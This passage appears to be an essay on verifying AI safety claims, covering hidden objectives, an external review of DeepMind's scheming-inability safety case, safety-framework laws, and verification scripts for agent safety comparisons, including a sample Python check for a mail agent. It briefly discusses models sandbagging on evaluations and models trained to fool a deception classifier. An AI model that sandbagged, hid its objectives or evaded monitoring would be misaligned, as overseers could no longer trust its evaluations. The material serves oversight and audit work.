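The argument is strongest as a point about logic, and Seth and Sankarapu limit it to severe risks. They accept that behavioural tests are often enough for narrower claims, such as whether a model shows bias. Their account of what governance demands is easier to dispute. SB 53 requires a company to publish a safety framework, which it can do without proving anything about hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu themselves distinguish what satisfies a law from what an outsider could verify. They checked only four of the 21 laws and policies they cover against the primary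 text, and some of their ratings depend on judgment.

One reply is that better tests can make hiding unlikely enough for practical purposes, as in aviation. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail far better than anyone understands how advanced AI might. That seems fair for now, but the argument could weaken as testers gain experience.

Structured access is a more promising reply. It lets outside experts examine a model's internals in a controlled setting without taking the weights away. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They want evaluators to have this kind of access, but observe that current voluntary arrangements mostly provide behavioural tests. They propose a trial combining three kinds of internal evidence, because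 any one of them could mislead. Parts of the trial are feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full trial isn't yet practical on the largest models. They acknowledge that developers could also train a model to look good to a known classifier.

Independent audits would help only as far as the auditor's access allows. An auditor limited to the public chatbot would face the same problem as GAO. One who could see test records and production settings could answer many ordinary questions, such as which checkpoint the company tested, whether the live service runs the same one, and which filters are on. Those answers would be a large improvement for most advertised safety features, even if the problem of hidden objectives remained unsolved.

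### What was missing from DeepMind's safety case

A safety case, the formal argument that a system is safe enough for a given purpose, ought to identify the system. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. A team of six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months examining it. Their report, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praises the clear presentation and the decision to release the evaluations openly, but lists several gaps in the description of what was supposed to be safe:

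| What the reviewers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| The system | No statement of whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails |
| The setting | "Internal deployment", without details of which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight |
| The harm | No definition of "severe harm" |
| The period | No account of what new behaviour would make the case invalid |
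| The decision | No clear indication of whether DeepMind used the case when deciding to deploy the model |

The reviewers didn't know which parts of the system the claim covered, so they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had tested the system it intended to use. That matters because a model that fails a task on its own might succeed with a search tool and a memory of earlier attempts, and guardrails might stop something that the model alone would do. The setting was also unclear, since "internal" could mean a small research group or Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

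Barrett and colleagues judged the evaluations to be moderate evidence that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. They noted that DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

DeepMind may have had some of the missing information but not published it. The reviewers had little contact with the company beyond an initial clarification and a chance for DeepMind to comment on a draft. They also judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, although it may have been a research exercise. Still, DeepMind could easily have added a sentence naming the checkpoint, the tools and the guardrails.

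### Laws that require documents or audits

Stelling and colleagues identified two jurisdictions with rules that refer to safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish theirs, including how they manage risks from internal use. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, and must then give its framework to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see less than the regulator does.

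A published framework is useful to a reviewer only if it commits the company to something definite. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what legally counts as a violation is still unclear. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Scores were low partly because phrases such as "may consider" left the companies free to decide later. The scores measure only written commitments, so a company could be doing more or less than it has committed to.

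Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

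## Verification scripts for published safety comparisons

A reader who doubts one cell in a table of safety features usually has to repeat the work behind it. Under a proposed norm, whoever publishes such a table would also publish a verification script, a program that fetches the named releases, repeats the checks and regenerates the table. Some projects already do part of this for their own results. Agent Security Harness's build fails when its test count is wrong, and anyone can recompute Sabot's scores from the saved traces. A script is even more important for a table that compares several makers' products, because the publisher may well sell one of them.

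### What the script needs

| Part | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions and hashes | The Mailhand 1.5.0 wheel and its SHA-256 hash | Everyone checks the same file |
| Counting rule | "A feature counts if an ordinary installation contains code for it" | The same standard applies to every product |
| One check per claim | A separate check for the approval prompt | A maker can dispute one cell without disputing the whole table |
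| Expected result | "Absent" for the approval prompt in 1.4.0 | A rerun can confirm a gap as well as a feature |
| Clear failure | An error that names the claim | A broken check doesn't look like a pass |
| Date | 5 December 2026 | Readers know how old the result is |
| Raw output | The complete log | Readers can see the evidence behind each result |

The script should use the hash of the file that users download. If it rebuilt the package and compared hashes, it would fail for most legitimate packages, because few rebuilds are byte-identical.

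A verification script should test for whatever the published table reports. The table lists no approval prompt for Mailhand 1.4.0, so if the script finds one, the table is wrong and the script should fail. The raw output is worth keeping in case the registry later removes the release and nobody can repeat the check.

### A script for Mailhand

Suppose a comparison credits Mailhand 1.5.0 with an hourly sending limit, a list of blocked recipients and an approval prompt. The script below looks for all three and runs the approval prompt. It assumes Mailhand is written entirely in Python and needs no other packages. Because the script runs Mailhand's code, it should be run on a disposable virtual machine.

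```
# Counting rule: a feature counts if the wheel defines its function.
# The approval prompt must also pass a trial.
import ast, datetime, hashlib, subprocess, sys, zipfile

WHEEL = "shipped/mailhand-1.5.0-py3-none-any.whl"
SHA256 = "PUT-THE-REVIEWED-HASH-HERE"
UNKNOWN = "could not be checked"

# Claim, function that should carry it out, expected result
CLAIMS = [
    ("limits hourly sending", "limit_sending", "present"),
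    ("blocks listed recipients", "check_recipient", "present"),
    ("asks for approval before sending", "require_approval", "present"),
]

# A person declines one reply and approves another.
TRIAL = f"""
import sys
sys.path.insert(0, {WHEEL!r})
from mailhand.replies import send_reply
sent = []
send_reply("declined", ask=lambda text: False, deliver=sent.append)
send_reply("approved", ask=lambda text: True, deliver=sent.append)
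print(sent)
"""

# Step 1: download the release and check its hash.
def download():
    subprocess.run([sys.executable, "-m", "pip", "download", "--no-deps",
                    "--only-binary=:all:", "--dest", "shipped",
                    "mailhand==1.5.0"], check=True)
    with open(WHEEL, "rb") as file:
        found = hashlib.sha256(file.read()).hexdigest()
    print("SHA-256:", found)
    if found != SHA256:
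        raise ValueError("this is not the file we reviewed")

# Step 2: look for a function in the shipped code.
def search(function):
    readable = True
    with zipfile.ZipFile(WHEEL) as wheel:
        for name in wheel.namelist():
            if name.endswith((".so", ".pyd")):
                readable = False    # compiled code
            elif name.endswith(".py"):
                for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(wheel.read(name))):
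                    if (isinstance(node, (ast.FunctionDef, ast.AsyncFunctionDef))
                            and node.name == function):
                        print("found in", name)
                        return "present"
    return "absent" if readable else UNKNOWN

# Step 3: run the approval prompt.
def trial():
    run = subprocess.run([sys.executable, "-I", "-c", TRIAL],
                         capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=60)
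    print(run.stdout, run.stderr)
    outcomes = {"['approved']": "present",
                "['declined', 'approved']": "absent"}
    return outcomes.get(run.stdout.strip(), UNKNOWN)

def check(function):
    try:
        result = search(function)
        if function == "require_approval" and result == "present":
            result = trial()
        return result
    except Exception as error:
        print(error)
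        return UNKNOWN

# Step 4: report every claim, and fail if any result is unexpected.
print("Date:", datetime.date.today())
try:
    download()
    ready = True
except Exception as error:
    print(error)
    ready = False

failed = False
for claim, function, expected in CLAIMS:
    result = check(function) if ready else UNKNOWN
    print(f"{claim}: {result} (expected: {expected})")
    failed = failed or result != expected
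sys.exit(1 if failed else 0)
```

Step 1 downloads the wheel without installing it. If the registry is unreachable or the hash is wrong, the script marks all three claims "could not be checked", because it doesn't have the file the table describes.

Step 2 parses the Python code instead of searching its text, so a comment that mentions `require_approval` doesn't count. The script can look for an exact name because the hash guarantees that the code hasn't changed. The reviewer has to read the code once for each release to find the right name. A missing function counts as "absent" only if the script could read all of Mailhand's code. If the wheel contains compiled files, the function might be in one of them.

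In step 3, a simulated user declines one reply and approves another. Any reply Mailhand sends goes to a list in memory, so no real email leaves the machine. If only the approved reply arrives, the prompt works. If both arrive, the function exists but doesn't stop the declined reply, and the script prints "absent". If neither arrives, the trial is inconclusive, because Mailhand may be unable to send email at all.

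Step 4 prints each result beside the expected one. If any pair differs, the script exits with an error code that automated systems treat as a failure. Everything the script prints can be saved as the raw output.

Most real products depend on other packages. Their verification scripts would also have to install those packages, specifying a version and hash for each, because an update to a dependency can change how the product behaves.

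### Why "absent" isn't enough

A script that can report only "present" or "absent" would have to use one of them for every check it couldn't complete. Using "absent" could mean that a brief registry outage produces a table listing Mailhand as having no safety features, while using "present" would give Mailhand credit for code that nobody had read.

Antivirus testing has had this problem. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) is an industry body whose members include antivirus vendors and test labs. In 2018 it reviewed a published product test whose ranking grid marked one vendor with a red arrow, even though the lab had never tested that vendor's product. The grid explained this in text, but the reviewers thought the arrow could still mislead readers.

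*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 AI agents using public documents. It uses "None" where the researchers confirmed that something was absent and "None found" where they found no public information. "None found" accounts for 227 of the index's 1,350 entries, including 135 of the 240 that concern safety. Writing "None" in all of those would have reported that many makers lacked features they may just not have documented.

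### Two published comparisons

Current practice falls far short of the norm, as two published comparisons show. Arcjet compared six agent frameworks, and OpenClaw compared itself with Hermes Agent, an open-source rival from the company Nous Research. Both publishers have an interest in the result.

| | Arcjet | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Date of review | 25 September 2026 | 27 August 2026 |
| Versions compared | None given | One development commit of each product |
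| Evidence | The frameworks' public documentation and Arcjet's own | Source code for Hermes, mostly documentation for OpenClaw |
| Script | None | None |

Readers of Arcjet's table can look up the same documentation, but it may have changed since September, and without version numbers they can't tell which release a cell describes. Using the same four questions for every framework is fair, but most of the answers name functions in Arcjet's own product, so they describe what Arcjet can do on each framework.

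The table has "None" for OpenAI's Agents SDK under blocking calls to MCP tools. According to the text above the table, this means that Arcjet's product can't block them. The SDK has its own guardrails that work with local MCP servers, but this is mentioned only below the table. Someone who copied just the table into a slide deck would probably conclude that the SDK has no such protection.

Running the products could also reveal differences that aren't visible in the table. The table lists screening of incoming text for all six frameworks, but on three of them the developer has to call Arcjet's `guard()` function directly. If Arcjet's service is unavailable, a direct call lets the text through by default, whereas Arcjet's ready-made wrappers for blocking tools refuse the tool call. A script could test this by disconnecting the service and trying each framework.

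OpenClaw's comparison is much easier to check. Many of its statements about Hermes link to a file at a fixed commit, and some to an exact line, so readers can see the same code the reviewer saw. OpenClaw describes the contrast as source-verified, not as a live test. For example, the reviewer concluded from the code that Hermes could save a fact again after a user had deleted it, but didn't reproduce this. A script could delete a fact, let the agent continue, and check whether the fact came back.

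Both commits were development snapshots, so the comparison doesn't establish what was in any release. *Comparison* (2026), a guide to OpenClaw and its alternatives, names releases instead, 2026.10.4 for OpenClaw and v0.22.2 for Hermes. It deliberately omits a security column, on the grounds that security depends more on how someone deploys a tool than on which tool they choose.

OpenClaw's comparison with Hermes examines the two products somewhat differently. The statements about OpenClaw mostly link to its own documentation, which can be wrong or change later. A paragraph on past problems covers only Hermes and includes a user's audit of version 0.8.0, which was already old at the time of the comparison. However, the comparison credits Hermes with several protections, and OpenClaw is open about its own product's limits in a list of things it does not claim.

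OpenClaw also warns against treating the number of published security advisories, which are public notices about flaws, as a safety score. On 27 August it had 647 and Hermes had none. OpenClaw would lose a ranking based on that number, but the warning is still right because such a ranking would favour projects that don't publish advisories. The rise in OpenClaw's total to 722 by 18 October doesn't mean that the product had become more dangerous.

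The hobby guide *Hermes vs OpenClaw* comes closest to the norm because it gives readers a script, `verify-comparison.sh`. But its instructions install the latest version of OpenClaw and whatever version of Hermes the project's installer provides. The guide's feature table describes the products as of mid-2026, so someone who follows the instructions in December will probably run the script on different versions from those in the table.

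### Testing the wrong thing

Even a script with fixed versions can pass while the claim in the table is false. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, explain this by separating the claim (what the author states), the artefact (what the computer runs) and the verdict (the result). A reliable tool gives the right verdict on the artefact, but it can't establish that the artefact matches the claim. They wrote about research results, such as theorems that an AI translates into a formal language for a computer to check, but safety claims have the same weakness.

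For Mailhand, the claim is that the agent asks for approval before sending. The artefact is the trial with two replies, and the verdict is "present". If Mailhand can also forward emails without asking for approval, the script passes but the claim is false. This kind of fault seems to be common. *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks*, a blog post by a security researcher, reports that most of the bugs found were checks missing from one of several routes to the same data.

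One precaution in the paper is to translate each artefact literally back into words and compare the result with the claim. Doing this for the Mailhand script is a little embarrassing:

| Claim | What the script tests |
|---|---|
| Limits hourly sending | The wheel defines a function called `limit_sending` |
| Blocks listed recipients | The wheel defines a function called `check_recipient` |
| Asks for approval before sending | `send_reply` holds back a declined reply when the caller provides a way to ask |

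The first two checks would accept a stub. The third doesn't establish that an ordinary installation prompts anyone, because the script supplied the `ask` function. All three may still be useful if the comparison shows the right-hand column beside the results. The reviewer could then improve the checks or narrow the claims.

A perturbation test can expose such gaps without much thought. The reviewer changes one thing that should affect the result and runs the check again. For example, the reviewer could copy the wheel, replace the contents of `limit_sending` with a line that always allows the email, and update the script's hash to match. The script would still print "present", so that check doesn't depend on the limit working. The same change to `require_approval` should switch the result to "absent". If it didn't, the trial would be testing something other than the approval requirement.

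Some claims are too ambiguous for one check. Eigner and colleagues give the example of a claim that the maximum of x·e^(−x), for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The actual maximum, at x = 1, is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Their program tested each reading separately, refuted the first and proved the second, and left a person to choose between them.

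Mailhand's limit of 50 emails an hour has a similar problem. If the count restarts on the hour, the agent can send 50 emails at 10:59 and another 50 at 11:00, staying within the limit for each clock hour while sending 100 emails in about a minute. A fair script would test the limit both by clock hour and over any 60-minute period, and print both results.

The paper also recommends fixing the list of claims before any tool runs, so that nobody can quietly replace a difficult claim with an easier one. If a tool is unreachable, the run stops instead of switching to another method. Two AI models may misread a claim in the same way, so their agreement on what it means isn't evidence that they are right.

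These precautions reduce the problem but don't remove it, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise. Its demonstration covered two short mathematical claims without the full audit, and one AI model wrote all the checks. Nobody has yet measured how many mismatches the method catches. For a safety table, someone who understands the product still has to read each claim and decide whether the check tests it.

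### Objections

Verification scripts become outdated because AI products change quickly. *Comparison* reports that OpenClaw publishes a release every few days. OpenClaw's comparison needed an added note about a Hermes snapshot dated 28 August, one day after the main review. In that snapshot, Hermes kept its local Python session running between tasks by default, and the setting that used to control this no longer had any effect.

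A comparison table goes stale just as fast without a script, and is harder to update. The result for Mailhand 1.5.0 remains true of that version, and the hash check prevents the script from passing on a different file. When 1.6.0 comes out, the reviewer can change the version and hash, rerun the script and concentrate on the results that changed. If a result changes to "absent", the reviewer should check the code before publication, since the developers may only have renamed a function.

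A more serious objection is that makers can build products to pass the test. Antivirus testers call one form of this a "golden sample", a version that a vendor prepares to do well in a test and doesn't distribute to ordinary users. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires vendors who formally take part in a test to disclose such differences between the tested and distributed versions. They must also disclose any feature they know prevents accurate testing, such as one that recognises the file names testers use.

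A script that downloads the public release avoids testing a version prepared specially for reviewers, but a product could still detect a published test. A maker could also add an empty function called `limit_sending` to pass a check that only looks for the name. The best defence is probably to run the features and keep some test cases private until the results are published. The reviewer can publish a hash of the private cases beforehand, so readers can later confirm that nobody changed them. If a maker responds by adding an approval prompt that works in every case, users are better off.

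The norm also favours open products. A script can inspect Mailhand's wheel but not a hosted service, so the service may be marked "could not be checked" on many features where its open rival has ticks. Those entries are accurate, and the service's customers can't check the features either, but it would be unfair to deduct points for them. A publisher who wants to rank both products could use only tests that work on both, such as sending the same 50 planted emails to each. The service's maker could also provide an auditor's report, which the table would label as a different kind of evidence.

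Verification scripts also take work to write. OpenClaw's table compares two products across 15 rows, so a complete script would need up to 30 checks. Some rows, such as who funds each project, need only a link. For the others, a publisher who has read the code already knows which file and function to check, so putting that in a script takes little extra work. Tests that run the product take much longer to write. A publisher with little time could script the claims that people rely on most, such as approvals and default settings, and mark the rest "from documentation".

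AI models can write much of the code, so the objection that verification scripts take too much work is weaker than it would have been a few years ago. A person still has to compare each check with the claim it tests, especially because some models in the OpenClaw guide's comparison accepted false claims without looking at the code.

### Who should run it

The publisher should run the script just before publication and keep the output. Makers can run it on each new version before release, so they can notice a missing feature before their users do. The publisher and the makers may all have a stake in the result, so someone with no stake should also run it at least once. AMTSO's standard requires published tests to disclose conflicts of interest, who paid for the test, and what other services the tester sells. A safety comparison could disclose the same things in a few lines.

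Vendors also need equal notice. In the test with the red arrow, AMTSO found that the lab hadn't properly notified every vendor in advance, which put some products at a significant disadvantage. AMTSO's 2019 standard requires at least five business days' notice.

AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists the exact version of each of the eight antivirus products tested. The lab gave notice of the test on 20 May, started it on 26 May and published the results on 24 August. Vendors could comment on the results until 1 September. Two of the eight vendors formally took part, but the lab also tested the other six vendors' products.

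### Disputes and corrections

A maker who disputes a result should be able to point to one check and provide a command that gives a different result on the same file. The publisher can then run both. If the maker is right about the code, the publisher fixes the script. If they disagree about what the claim means, the publisher can give each reading its own row. If they still can't agree, the publisher should print the maker's comment beside the result, with a reply.

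AMTSO's standard lets testers ask for evidence to support a dispute, which seems reasonable. It also lets them charge for handling disputes, or handle them only for paying clients, as long as they disclose the policy. A public safety table shouldn't copy that rule, because a volunteer project that couldn't pay might have to leave an error uncorrected.

Disputes can reveal real mistakes in a comparison without changing its results. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* describes an antivirus test in which vendors filed 38 disputes about the files used. The lab accepted 25, and none of the rankings changed.

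Many makers won't respond to requests for corrections. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies in their index four weeks to correct its entries. Only 23% replied in any form, and substantive comments covered only four of the 30 agents. Silence is therefore weak evidence that a maker agrees, and makers need a way to report errors after publication. The index has a permanent correction form, and OpenClaw accepts corrections through its public repository.

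OpenClaw's own page shows why corrections need a record. An earlier version of OpenClaw's comparison also said that the reviewer had verified every claim against the source code of Hermes, using a commit from 25 August. Several statements had changed by the time OpenClaw refreshed the review on 27 August:

| Subject | Earlier text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes's plugin interface | A list of hooks, one registration call and seven permission IDs | A broad interface, whose size the seven IDs don't measure |
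| Watching a Hermes agent work | Terminal output only | Also visual, through other tools |
| An audit of Hermes | Independent, with 13 critical or high-severity findings | A user's report on version 0.8.0, with the user's own severity ratings |
| `gateway.roles`, an OpenClaw access control | Shipped in August 2026 | Present in the August source snapshot |

The new text is more careful, and the last row fixes a possible gap between the branch and the release. But the page has no note of what changed or why. Hermes itself may have changed in those two days, so someone who relied on the earlier text can't easily tell which statements were wrong.

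A correction means that the table was wrong about a release, while an update means that the product has changed. Readers need to know which has happened, because only a correction affects decisions they made about the old version. Mailhand's impersonation warning, which an earlier review didn't find in the code, could lead to a note like this:

On 9 December 2026, we corrected our listing for the impersonation warning in Mailhand 1.5.0 from absent to present. Our script looked for a function called `warn_sender`, but the developers showed us that the function is called `flag_lookalike`. Mailhand has not changed. The old script and its output are still available.
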